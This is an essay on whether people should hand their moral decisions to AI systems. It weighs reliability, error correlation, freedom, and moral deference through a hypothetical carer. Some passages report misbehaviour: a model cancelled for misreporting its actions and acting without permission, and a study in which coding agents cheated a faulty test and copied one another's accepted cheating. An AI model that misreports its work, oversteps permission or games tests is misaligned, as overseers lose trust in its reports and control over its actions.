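A system can also go wrong when its designers mean well. Lara and Deckers mention programming errors and physical faults such as a short circuit. A defender might reply that a superior moral agent would notice and correct its own errors. It could do this with a slip in arithmetic, but a fault in the standard it uses to check itself would pass that check.

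Hardware faults are now a fairly weak objection, because engineers can run the same calculation on separate machines and compare the results. Design errors are more serious. In a language model, there may be no faulty line of code to find, because programmers don't write its moral rules by hand. Training can instead produce bad behavior that nobody intended.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision the company confirmed. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. It did worse than its predecessor in both respects. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite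 Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had earlier described the model as state of the art in areas including science and professional work.

It is reassuring that OpenAI found these faults before the release. But the case shows that a more capable model can also be less trustworthy, so success at hard tasks is poor evidence of good moral conduct. Dishonesty about one's own actions is an especially bad fault in a judge. If the system tells Anna that it has read the inspection reports for three care homes but has read only one, its recommendation may be worthless even if its reasoning is faultless.

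People lie and cut corners too, but as long as developers can't reliably predict which faults a new model will have, nobody can assume its error rate will match the one measured in the previous model.

### Mussels and moral judgement

Lara and Deckers also deny that a machine can make moral judgements at all. In their view, a computer can respond only to features that somebody specified in advance, so they expect it to go on treating Geoff's talking animals as mussels. They argue that children come to reject what their parents taught them, whereas a computer can change its approach only if someone designed it to.

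As a prediction about behaviour, this now looks wrong. A current model that heard Geoff's story would very likely understand the point. Language models learn from writing rather than from a list of the features that matter, and that writing includes many stories about talking animals and people who regret not listening to them.

Sparks makes a deeper version of the objection, which applies even if the machine overlooks nothing. Sparks distinguishes decisions that merely have moral consequences, such as a risk score in a criminal case, from real moral judgements, which are about what is good or right. Someone who takes "right" to mean only "producing the most happiness" can never ask whether producing the most happiness is right in a particular case. Sparks argues that such a person isn't making moral judgements, even if everything they do turns out well, because moral judgement requires being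 able to ask of any goal whether to pursue it.

Sparks thinks a machine lacks this distance from its goals if it is trained only to predict people's moral judgements, or if it is certain what people want and simply tries to provide it. Nobody yet knows how to build a machine with this distance, but Sparks sees no reason to think it is impossible.

An AI that makes moral decisions for a person only needs to decide well, but how well it decides depends partly on whether it can question its goals. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food, drink and daughter turned to gold too. Similarly, an AI told to keep someone safe might recommend confining them to a locked room if it could never question that goal.

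Researchers can partly test this ability by giving a model a rule that usually works, then a case in which following it would be cruel. Passing is not entirely reassuring, because the model may also depart from instructions when it shouldn't. OpenAI cancelled a model partly for going beyond what users had asked. People want a system that departs from its instructions only when the instructions are wrong, and to check whether it does, they need to know which instructions are wrong.

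### Whether moral progress would stop

The last objection, from Lara and Deckers, is that a machine that made everyone's decisions would preserve the morality of the year it was built. This matters because some of today's moral views will probably look as bad one day as the old defences of slavery do now. Lara and Deckers follow John Stuart Mill in thinking that progress needs dissent. Sparks makes a similar point about machines that copy the judgements of imperfect people at one time and place.

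Developers replace language models every few months, so the models are not fixed in the way Lara and Deckers imagined. A model can also give the best arguments for a view that hardly anyone holds, because its training data includes dissenters as well as the majority. If Anna asks whether buying the cheapest eggs is wrong, it can tell her what critics of intensive farming say, which may be more than her friends would tell her.

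But someone has to decide what the next model should learn, and that decision could slow progress. If a developer in 1850 had trained a model on everything in print, the training data would have included the abolitionists' writing but much less by enslaved people, many of whom were forbidden by law to learn to write. If the developer had then adjusted the model until the paying public liked its answers, it would probably have recommended gradual reform and compensation for slaveholders.

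Full delegation would make this worse. Today, a developer can compare a model with people who have formed their views independently. If everyone followed the model for thirty years, most of what people wrote and approved of would reflect its earlier verdicts, so developers would be training its successors largely on those verdicts. The objection therefore still applies to delegating everything permanently, but it is much weaker against delegating some decisions while people go on arguing about the rest.

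Bentham's Bulldog requires AIs whose values can change as they reflect, but those values could get worse as well as better. If a system came to treat broken promises as less serious, people would need to know whether the change was an improvement, and they would be poorly equipped to tell if they had given up moral argument.

### One mistake made a thousand times

A low error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose a thousand people face the same moral question, each has a 20% chance of getting it wrong, and their errors are independent. They will make about 200 mistakes. If they instead all follow one system with a 10% error rate, they will all get the same answer, so there will be either no mistakes or a thousand, with an average of 100.

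| Who decides | Chance of error | Mistakes on one question | Average | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand independent people | 20% each | Usually between 175 and 225 | 200 | A large majority and a minority |
| One system for everyone | 10% | None or 1,000 | 100 | Everyone agrees, right or wrong |

On average, the system is twice as good as a person. But when people judge independently, their disagreement shows that something needs discussion, and in this example the majority is almost certain to be right. When the system is wrong, everyone agrees, so there is no sign of a mistake.

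If Anna's five friends are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time, which beats a single system that is right 90% of the time. Shared biases shrink this advantage, and when a whole society agrees on something terrible, there is no disagreement to warn people either. The all-or-nothing result is also an extreme case, because families differ and a real system would usually be right about some of them and wrong about others. A system comes closest to that extreme when the error is in its standard, for example if it always gives old wishes too little weight.

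People could consult several AIs instead of one. If three systems were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. But developers train their models on much the same writing, so the errors will overlap, and they will overlap even more if the systems have access to one another's work.

AI agents can quickly stop judging independently of one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and could be passed only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too.

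If five agents each cheated 7% of the time, independently, a majority would cheat about three times in a thousand. But if the agents could see one accepted cheat, a majority would nearly always cheat. A committee of AIs therefore offers little protection unless its members answer before seeing the others' answers.

Catching cheats did not reliably deter later agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better when no cheat had yet been accepted. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

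Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always carry over from one problem to the next.

Cheating on a programming test is different from misjudging what a daughter owes her father, and moral errors may spread less easily among AI agents. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. So AI agents don't inevitably share misconduct, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right unless they reached their conclusions separately.

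### What test could establish that an AI judges better

Researchers can already test a system's factual knowledge by giving it cases it has never seen, and its consistency by asking the same question in several wordings. To test whole decisions, they need to see what happens to people. Microsoft plans a study of this kind for diagnosis with a Boston hospital. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians reach independently.

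A moral version might recruit families in Anna's position and randomly assign each to decide alone, to decide with an AI's advice, or to agree to follow the AI's decision. The advised group is essential because delegation has to do better than people can with good advice. After a year, assessors who didn't know each family's group would record injuries, the parents' distress, the carers' health and whether the families had kept their promises.

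Researchers would have to choose these measures in advance, and each reflects a view about what matters. But researchers would not always have to say how much each one matters. If the families who followed the AI did at least as well on every measure and better on some, the AI decided better by the standards of anyone who cares only about those things. If their parents were safer but the families had broken more promises, whether the AI decided better would depend on how much keeping promises matters compared with safety, which the trial couldn't settle.

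If assessors could classify each decision as right or wrong, the trial would need about 200 families per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference between 80% and 90% accuracy. Measuring the rate of rare disasters would take many more, since even 3,000 decisions without a disaster would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in a thousand. The trial would also need many different dilemmas, because one system can make the same mistake everywhere, and 200 families with the same dilemma would test its standard only once. Researchers would have to repeat at least part of the trial for each new model.

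Testing the standard itself is harder. Researchers could train a model only on writing from before 1800 and ask it about slavery and the rights of women. If its answers were much better than those of most writers of that period, that would suggest that such systems can improve on the morality they learn from. The evidence would be imperfect, since the model could be repeating abolitionists who had published by then, and the researchers would be judging its answers by present-day standards.

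Another approach would compare the AI's verdicts with what people think after long reflection. The AI and a group of ordinary people would each record a verdict on a set of hard cases. A separate panel, including care home residents and their sons and daughters, would then discuss the cases for several weeks. The panel would not see the AI's verdicts or arguments, because these might persuade it. If the panel's conclusions matched the AI's verdicts much more often than they matched the group's first answers, the AI would have anticipated what people conclude after careful thought. That would give Anna some reason to trust it about her father's wish. Doctors would still have a better reason to trust a diagnosis, because a panel can think for weeks and still be wrong.

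## Whether a person who follows the AI is still free

Suppose the AI passes every test anyone can devise, and Anna decides to follow its moral verdicts from now on. Even with good reason to trust it, she may wonder whether she is still running her own life. Berber distinguishes freedom from coercion, freedom to fall and self-directedness, and thinks that a person who lets an AI make her moral decisions keeps only the first.

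Berber cares about autonomy partly because praise and blame depend on it. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, people are responsible only for what they do voluntarily and can control. If a threat or a drug makes someone behave better, the good behaviour isn't fully hers, so it doesn't show that she has improved. But people also value freedom for reasons unrelated to praise and blame, and those reasons matter more here.

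### Whether the choice is voluntary

The argument about coercion began with moral enhancement by drugs and genetic modification. In 2008, Persson and Savulescu argued that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes their reason, that the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. In *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias* (2014), Vojin Rakić proposed making it voluntary instead. Berber takes him to mean that even a technique that undermines freedom can count as moral enhancement if the person freely chooses it. By that standard, Anna is free because she chose to sign up.

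Rakić's own standard is stricter. In a note to *Moral Bioenhancement and Free Will* (2017), he considers people who volunteer to connect themselves irreversibly to a machine that controls some of their decisions. He objects, "Only the initial act is voluntary. The rest is compulsion." They may also have joined because someone misled them about the benefits. By this standard, Anna is free only if she agreed freely at the start and is still able to stop.

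Rakić also distinguishes political freedom from free will. Political freedom comes in degrees, so a speed limit takes away a little of it. Free will, he argues, is all or nothing, and an outside power that changes even a few of a person's decisions takes it away. On this distinction, a law that required Anna to obey the AI would restrict her political freedom but leave her free will intact, because she could still decide to keep her father at home and pay the fine. Existing laws already restrict people in this way, though none covers every moral decision a person makes.

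Governments can also apply pressure without passing such a law. Rakić at first suggested rewarding people who accepted enhancement with lower taxes, better pensions, and housing and school allowances. Rakić and Ćirković (2021), in *A Future Political Framework for Moral Enhancement*, concede that this contains elements of coercion, because it puts pressure on everyone else to follow. They would instead make enhancement the default and let people opt out. People who opted out might struggle to find work and lose tax reductions, retirement benefits and housing allowances. They argue that this is not coercive, because people who opt out give up these privileges of their own free will.

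It is hard to see how rewarding people who follow the AI differs from penalising those who refuse. If Anna receives €3,000 a year for following it and her neighbour receives nothing because he refuses, it makes no difference to him whether the state calls the money a reward or a penalty. Rakić and Ćirković's better reply is that people who refuse could form associations with their own rules, under a state that does little except protect its citizens. But if Anna refused, she would have to find an association that had a job for her and a doctor for her father.

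Milder pressure doesn't make her choice involuntary. If her brother thinks she is foolish to decide without the AI, she can put up with that. But if refusing to use it would mean losing her carer's allowance, she probably can't afford to refuse. A sensible test is whether she would lose something she needs or would otherwise have a right to. An employer or an insurer could put her in that position as easily as a government could.

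### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) takes the phrase "freedom to fall" from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris locates freedom in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. For him, if people could not do wrong, doing right would not be a choice, and he sees no virtue in doing what one has to do.

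Savulescu and Persson tested this idea in 2012 with a thought experiment about a computer called the God Machine. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu 2016) describes a machine that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. When a man is about to decide to murder, torture or rape someone, it makes him change his mind or forget the idea. It does not prevent lesser wrongs such as petty theft, because Persson and Savulescu regard interference with freedom as bad in itself and think it can be justified only by preventing something worse.

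*Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* questions whether the idea of a machine deleting a single intention is intelligible, because beliefs, desires and intentions depend on one another. A man who means to poison his rival presumably hates him and expects to gain from his death. If the machine deletes only the intention, he may soon form it again. If it also deletes the hatred, it changes far more about him than one decision.

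Harris finds the machine horrific. Persson and Savulescu reply that most people would never trigger it, and they borrow an argument from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a device in Anna's brain would stop her from deciding to abandon her father, but she never considers it. She looks after him for the same reasons she would have without the device, so she deserves the same credit. Similarly, a man who stays in a room because he likes it there stays freely, even if the door is locked and he doesn't know it.

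In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) answers that people can lose a freedom they never try to use. If a government secretly cancels a woman's passport, she is not free to travel, even if she never leaves home again. If someone swaps a dying man's hoarded painkillers for sugar pills, the man loses the power to choose when he dies, whether or not he ever takes them.

Both sides seem to be right, because Harris values the freedom to fall for two reasons. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that he thinks both autonomy and virtue require it. Frankfurt's argument answers the point about virtue well, since the idle device adds nothing to Anna's reasons. But the cancelled passport shows that an idle device can still reduce autonomy by removing an option. The option to commit murder, however, is less obviously worth having than a passport.

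The philosopher David DeGrazia says that he could not stab an innocent person who posed no threat. His own settled values stop him, so he thinks he refrains freely even though he could not do otherwise. By contrast, he accepts that a chip that changed his mind for him would make him unfree to perform the acts it blocked, even if he had welcomed it. But he denies that freedom always takes priority, and he would accept enhancement that reduced everyone's freedom by a quarter if it also ended war and starvation. He also thinks a chip that prevented only rape and child abuse might be worthwhile even for the sake of the would-be offender's own freedom, because it would keep him out of prison.

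If free will is all or nothing, as Rakić believes, nobody can lose a quarter of it. But then a machine that intervened once in a man's life, to stop him from committing a murder, would take as much free will from him as a machine that made all his decisions, which is hard to believe.

Another objection concerns who holds the power. In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow uses philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree when they live at someone else's mercy, even if that person never interferes with them. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. Sparrow argues that people would likewise be unfree under a God Machine, even if it intervened only against wrongdoing.

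Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review what the machine prevents. But some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would be permanently forbidden, and the machine would stop the assembly's members from deciding otherwise. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, call the machine a "police machine" and doubt that elections would make it acceptable, because a government would still prescribe what people may will.

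### Being told what to do and being unable to refuse

The God Machine changes a person's decision, whereas a substitutive system only tells Anna what to do. She can refuse unless something else enforces the instruction.

| Arrangement | Can Anna decide against the verdict? | Can she act on her own decision? |
|---|---|---|
| She has agreed to follow the AI | Yes | Yes |
| A law requires her to follow it | Yes | Yes, if she can bear the penalty |
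| An AI agent signs the contract for her | Yes, if she knows about it | Only if she stops the agent in time |
| An implant controls her behaviour | Yes | No |
| A God Machine covers every moral choice | No | She never has a contrary decision to act on |

Berber's claim that substitution cancels the freedom to fall seems too strong when people use the system voluntarily. A driver can't take a wrong turn while she obeys a perfect satnav, but she can still choose to disobey it.

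Harris's own account of freedom also suggests that Anna is still free. The AI tells her what is good, but she is as free as before to choose whether to do it. Harris objects to measures that make wrongdoing impossible, and contrasts them with measures that give people moral, legal and prudential reasons to refrain. A verdict that Anna trusts gives her a reason to follow it, but doesn't make it impossible for her to do otherwise.

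Berber's claim is much more plausible when AI agents act for people. When the AI only gives Anna a verdict, nothing happens until she signs, but if an agent has authority to sign, the move goes ahead unless she intervenes. She can do that only if she knows about the contract before the agent signs it. She is still free to refuse, but refusing takes more attention and effort than going along, which takes none.

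The God Machine and voluntary substitution therefore threaten freedom in different ways. The machine removes a few options that hardly anyone should want. Voluntary substitution leaves every option in place, but the person stops using her own judgement in all kinds of decisions, including those in which several choices would have been decent. If Anna has lost something, it is more likely to be her self-directedness than her freedom to fall.

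### Directing one's own life

Berber allows that self-directed people can rely on others as long as they keep the capacity to direct themselves. Everyday life offers some comparisons. A gambler who asks the local casinos to turn him away for a year can't play when he is later tempted, but the ban carries out his own judgement about himself. A widow who hires a financial adviser may not understand each investment, but she has told him what the money is for and can dismiss him. A conscript, by contrast, follows orders whose purpose he didn't choose, from an officer he can't leave.

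Like the gambler, Anna committed herself in advance when she agreed to follow the AI, but he knew exactly what he was giving up, and she has no idea what the AI will tell her next year. Like the widow, she can end the arrangement. But the widow's adviser doesn't decide what her money is for, whereas a substitutive system decides whether keeping a promise to Anna's father matters more than keeping him safe, which makes Anna closer to the conscript in that respect.

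DeGrazia gives a more exact definition, on which someone acts autonomously if she does something because she prefers to, has that preference because she identifies with it, and doesn't identify with it mainly because of influences she would find alienating on careful reflection. Anna could meet all these conditions. She prefers to do what the AI decides, is content to be someone who does so, and would remain content if she knew exactly how she had come to trust it.

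But Anna prefers the policy of following the AI. She may have no view of her own on whether safety outweighs an old wish, and the AI directs her on that question. So Berber's verdict that substitution completely undermines self-directedness seems right about the decision to move her father, but too strong about her life as a whole, since she chose to make her decisions this way and can reverse that choice.

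Consent doesn't remove the worry entirely. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* objects to drugs that alter moral emotions because, even with consent, they bypass the person's reasoning and make her a "passive recipient". Education usually demands effort from the learner. Following an AI's verdict also bypasses Anna's reasoning about her father. But unlike a drug, the verdict doesn't act directly on her emotions, so she can go back to judging for herself if she hasn't lost the ability.

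Whether Anna is still free depends partly on who chose the system's values. If she discovered that a company that owns care homes had adjusted those values, she would probably feel used, and so fail DeGrazia's last condition. If she had picked this system over two others because it gave more weight to old people's wishes, its verdicts would be closer to her own.

Whether a person can withdraw from the system probably matters even more to her freedom than whether she chose its values. If she chooses them at thirty and can never change them, the choice she made then still governs her life at sixty. A monk who didn't write the rule of his order may be more self-directed than she is, if he thinks about the rule every year and could leave. If she can withdraw, she can correct a bad choice of values, but if she can't, having chosen well won't help her if she later wants to leave.

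The same ability to leave would weaken Sparrow's objection as applied to AI advice. A company that could change the system's values overnight would have some power over Anna, but much less if she could see the change and stop following the system the next day.

A person can stop delegating her moral decisions to an AI only if she notices that she has handed them over. Berber, drawing on Danaher, fears that people will give up decisions gradually as automated systems spread, without explicitly agreeing to it, until they only approve what a machine has decided. Nobody would have forced them, but they would never have made the choice to delegate, which was supposed to keep them free.

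### Whether a freer world is worth more evil

Suppose people could withdraw but hardly ever did, because the AI's decisions were so much better. Berber compares such a world with one that some theologians and philosophers say God chose not to create.

The comparison starts from the problem of evil, the puzzle of why an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would allow so much evil. One answer is that God could have made a world with less evil by denying people free will, but that world would have been worse. This answer assumes that reducing evil requires limiting freedom, and that free will is valuable enough to outweigh the harm people do with it. Berber asks whether someone who accepts this answer should also refuse a less harmful world in which machines make the decisions.

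In a world where people let AI make their moral decisions, as in the world without free will that God rejected, people don't act as moral agents, and there is less evil as a result. But people who had delegated their decisions would still have free will and could change their minds, which nobody could do in the world God rejected. Berber accepts this difference, but replies that if people permanently stopped acting as moral agents, the consequences would be the same as if they had no free will. The reduction in evil is also less certain with delegation, since it depends on engineers building systems that judge better than people do.

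That reply understates the difference. A believer who thinks God wanted people to be free presumably also thinks God hoped they would choose well. People who could do wrong but freely follow good guidance come closer to fulfilling that hope than people who have no choice. The comparison is a stronger objection to compulsory or irrevocable delegation, which Rakić would reject anyway.

Persson and Savulescu think a God who lets people torture children is probably not perfectly good, so they would hardly accept his supposed choice to allow evil as a guide. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller defends the view that a world without moral evil could be worse than one in which people are free to do evil and do it. The guest editorial *Enhancements* describes this view as paradoxical, because the bad would then sometimes be better than the good, but Hauskeller accepts the paradox. He also thinks that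 even voluntary moral enhancement is in tension with freedom.

Berber describes three ways out of the dilemma without choosing between them. The first is to hand the decisions over to the AI and accept what Berber calls machine paternalism. Ethics would then be less about who is responsible and more about protecting those who can suffer harm.

The second is to stop using such systems. Some philosophers want to ban autonomous weapons because nobody could answer for their mistakes. Others would ban only opaque models, and only for high-stakes decisions. Berber warns that bans can hold back useful technology and may cause more harm in the long run.

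The third option is to let a person make the final decision after the system has explained its reasons. In theory this is the most attractive, since it would keep people's autonomy and most of the benefit. But the explanations may be hard to produce, and in medicine patients may die while waiting for a human to decide. Someone who disagrees with the system may also give in because she expects more blame if she overrides it and is wrong. And if she does override it and is wrong, somebody suffers, so the original dilemma returns in every such disagreement.

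The person who suffers is often not the one whose freedom is at stake. Persson and Savulescu quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who tells his brother about a couple who systematically abused their little daughter. People say that humanity could not have known good and evil without such things, and Ivan asks why anyone should know them "when it costs so much". Persson and Savulescu conclude that any good in the freedom to do such things is vanishingly small beside the harm to the victim. A murder victim also loses every freedom she had, so even someone who cared only about freedom would have a reason to prevent murder.

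Some critics would risk human survival to preserve freedom. Harris writes that he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival, though he admits he might lack the courage when the time came. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* quotes Rakić as saying that compulsory enhancement might make humanity's survival more certain, but only by giving up a key part of what makes human existence distinctive. Risking one's own life for freedom is admirable, but it is much harder to justify risking the lives of people who might have preferred to live.

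The objection about victims is weaker in ordinary cases. The God Machine prevents atrocities, while Anna is trying to do right by her father and may misjudge how unhappy he would be in a home. Her mistake might give him some bad months, and it is not absurd to think that a family's freedom to make such decisions is worth an occasional mistake of that size. When a choice affects only the person who makes it, a mistake has no other victims.

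### What would settle the dispute

Better evidence about the AI's accuracy would not settle this dispute, because Berber's dilemma already assumes that the AI decides better. The dispute is mainly about how much it matters that people make their own decisions, even if they sometimes decide badly. One way to think about this is to imagine not knowing whether one will be Anna or her father. Someone who would still want Anna to decide must think her agency is worth a risk to themselves, while someone who would want the AI to decide may have valued Anna's freedom mainly because they pictured themselves in her place.

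How much risk people would accept to preserve the freedom to make moral decisions may depend on the decision. Few people would accept a greater risk of murder so that others could remain free to commit it, but many might accept a slightly greater risk of ending up in the wrong care home if their family would otherwise stop thinking about which one was right for them.

Researchers could test whether people can withdraw in practice. They could ask people who had followed a system for a year to do without it for a month, and count how many managed and how many went straight back. If participants had consented to occasional misleading advice, researchers could also have the system recommend something that conflicts with a value each person had stated at the start, and see who noticed and refused. They would also need to find out what people lose by refusing to follow the system, such as an allowance,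 cheaper insurance or a place on a waiting list.

Berber's comparison with a world without free will would look far-fetched if most people could stop following the AI without much trouble or expense. If hardly anyone could, a person who agreed to follow it at thirty would be in much the same position as Rakić's volunteers, for whom only the first step was voluntary.

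## Whether it is enough to do the right thing on someone else's word

Suppose the AI's moral judgment is better than Anna's, and she can stop following it whenever she likes. On its recommendation, she moves her father against his wishes, and this is the right thing to do. When a friend asks what made it right, Anna can only say that the AI recommended it.

Most people believe that matter consists of atoms because a teacher told them so, and few would object to this, even though most of them couldn't defend the belief. Moral beliefs seem different. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, imagines someone wondering whether it is acceptable to eat meat. The person can take a friend's word that animals suffer, and can weigh the friend's arguments. But many people find it odd if she concludes that eating meat is wrong only because the friend says so. Philosophers who think there is something wrong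 with such deference are called pessimists, and their opponents are called optimists.

One explanation for the oddness is that reliable moral judges are hard to identify, because people disagree so much. But Hills points out that this disagreement gives the woman just as much reason to doubt her own judgement. The oddness also remains when the source is reliable. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell imagines an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. He thinks there would be something less than ideal about people who simply believed its answers, even if they knew it was reliable. So the pessimists' complaint applies to substitution even if the AI is the oracle that Berber assumes.

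### Knowing what is right without knowing why

Hills thinks Anna lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why something is right or wrong. This grasp consists of several abilities. Suppose Anna should move her father because he didn't foresee the danger when he made his wish. If she understands this, she can follow the explanation and give it in her own words. She can also work out the conclusion when told only the reason, and the reason when told only the conclusion. And she can do both in a similar case, such as that of an aunt who made the same wish and is now lonely but safe.

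A bare verdict gives Anna none of these abilities, so it won't help her with the aunt. Hills also thinks her action would lack moral worth if she relied on it, because only right actions done for the right reasons have moral worth. Kant described two shopkeepers who give customers the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third who does so only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he did not act for the reasons that make it right, so his action has no moral worth.

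Howell is a pessimist too, but he rejects this argument. Sally and Bobby both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, and Sally tells it because lying is wrong. The priest is the source of her belief but not her reason for acting. In the same way, Anna could move her father because it is right. Hills could answer that "because it is right" doesn't say what makes it right. That is fair, but Anna knows about the stove and the wandering. She can't explain why the danger outweighs his wish, but neither could plenty of people who decide such things for themselves.

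Hills faces a general difficulty. Fileva (2022) notes in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* that people often rely on intuitions they can't explain. For example, they judge some versions of the runaway trolley problem differently from others, and philosophers have struggled to say what justifies the difference. Yet few philosophers object to relying on intuition. *The New Puzzle of Moral Deference* (2020) makes a similar objection, and argues that deference sometimes puts people in a better position than intuition does to act with moral worth. So a lack of understanding can't be all that seems wrong with Anna's answer to her friend.

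### Deference and character

Howell's own explanation is that deference bypasses a person's character. A generous woman believes that she should give, wants to give, and is glad when she has given. The belief, the desire and the gladness support one another, but someone else's verdict supplies only the belief. Someone who hears from a knowledgeable friend that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera may believe it and still feel nothing when he listens to it. That does little harm, but if he believes on good authority that suffering is bad and feels nothing when he sees it, something is wrong with him.

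Howell compares two characters, Urkel and Ursula. Urkel knows moral theory thoroughly and can justify his conclusions at length, but he has no moral intuitions, so he has to look up whether needless pain is bad. Ursula is poor at explaining herself and leaves the theory to others, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Urkel meets Hills's standard of understanding better than Ursula does, yet Howell finds something admirable in Ursula that Urkel lacks.

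The criticism is of the person rather than the act. Hills replies that deference could be a first step towards virtue, because someone who learns from another person that he should help the needy may come to care about helping them. Anna already cares, since she loves her father and dreads the drive to the home. She is much more like Ursula facing a hard question than like Urkel. Howell's objection would fully apply to her only if she had to ask the AI whether her father's fear mattered at all.

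### The risk of relying on oneself

The optimists' main argument is about the people who suffer when someone judges badly. *Moral Deference* starts from the philosopher David Enoch's idea that people have a duty to minimise the risk of their own wrongdoing. In *A defense of moral deference*, Enoch (2014) tells a story about a colleague called Alon, which Dowding (2023) quotes at length in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*.

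Whenever Israel goes to war, Enoch tends at first to think the war is justified. Within a few weeks he sees it much more critically and is ashamed of his earlier view. Alon makes the same criticisms from the first day. Now another war breaks out. Enoch again thinks Israel is largely in the right, and Alon again disagrees, although Alon knows no facts that Enoch doesn't. Enoch thinks that if he had to cast the deciding vote on funding the war, he should vote as Alon would, because otherwise he would expose other people to a needless risk of being wronged.

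It would be strange for Enoch to put the moral worth of his vote first. People who die in an unjust war are no better off because the voter thought for himself, and Anna's father gains nothing from a mistake that was all her own. Hills can accept most of this. She treats moral understanding as an ideal, and compares deciding for oneself with drinking in moderation. A temperate person has one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't do the same. Likewise, some people do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Anna may be one of them after three nights without sleep. If so, Hills and Enoch disagree mainly about whether she loses anything by relying on someone else.

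Dowding objects that Enoch trusts Alon only because Enoch later comes to agree with him. Alon predicts what Enoch will think once the patriotic excitement has passed, which shows that Alon stays calm, not that he has superior moral knowledge. That distinction would matter little to the victims of the war, but Dowding's objection helps show how Anna could come to trust an AI. She could write down its verdicts, make her own decisions, and see some months later which she thought were right. A long record of coming round to the AI's view would be some evidence in its favour, even without a list of correct answers.

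But the record would be weak evidence if the AI had persuaded her to agree. Enoch seems to change his mind as the war goes on, whereas Anna might discuss every decision with the AI until she agreed with it. She would also add nothing to the record once she stopped judging for herself, and the developer might soon replace the model. Her reason for trusting the AI on any one occasion therefore depends on whether she has judged for herself on many others.

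### Ordinary advice and handing over decisions

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that moral deference is ordinary. A couple planning their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents, who are richer than hers, for a bigger contribution. A schoolgirl can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her. In each case they ask a friend whose judgement they trust and accept the answer. They have a stake in the matter, so thinking about it further would mostly give them more chances to talk themselves into what suits them. The friend may also be better at recognising unfairness or bullying, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

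Sliwa explains the odd cases differently. In one, a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. Sliwa's explanation is that the man is at fault for needing to ask, but since he doesn't know, phoning is the best thing he can do. Relying on a friend's view about eating meat is unwise for a different reason. Thoughtful people disagree about it, and there is no particular reason to expect one friend to be right. It would be equally unwise for the owner of a painting that might be a Monet to settle the question by believing one of several experts who disagree.

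Fileva finds it unclear when Sliwa thinks deference is acceptable, because having to ask an easy question reveals a moral defect, and the answer to a controversial one is unreliable. Sliwa's examples suggest that deference is acceptable when a person is too close to a question to answer it well but a sensible outsider could. Anna's difficulty is partly of this kind, since she is exhausted and feels guilty. How to weigh an old wish against a present danger is a harder question, because outsiders disagree about it too.

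Sliwa's defence of ordinary advice does not extend to full substitution. She describes Maria, who has so little self-confidence that she lets her husband make all her moral decisions. Sliwa finds this very troubling and says that Maria seems to have given up as an agent. Someone who takes advice relies on another person for a belief and then decides what to do, whereas Maria leaves the decision itself to her husband. A substitutive system would make Anna's moral decisions for her, as Maria's husband does for Maria.

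A defender of substitution can reply that Maria's real problem is her low opinion of herself, and that her husband may be no wiser than she is. Someone who hands her decisions to a demonstrably better judge for her father's sake need not think herself worthless. That seems right, but it means her motive matters. Sliwa also describes a woman who asks her mother what to do so that she can blame her mother afterwards, and an observer might not be able to tell the two women apart.

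Fileva defends a moderate pessimism, the view that moral deference always needs a justification, while ordinary deference usually doesn't. Anna can let a friend work out a restaurant tip just because it is convenient, but she is expected to try to think through a moral question herself before deferring. Substitution reverses this presumption, because Anna would defer on every moral question unless something stopped her. A good record might justify deference in many cases at once, as Alon's does, but only in cases like those in the record. Alon's record on wars gives Enoch little reason to defer to him about care homes.

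### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

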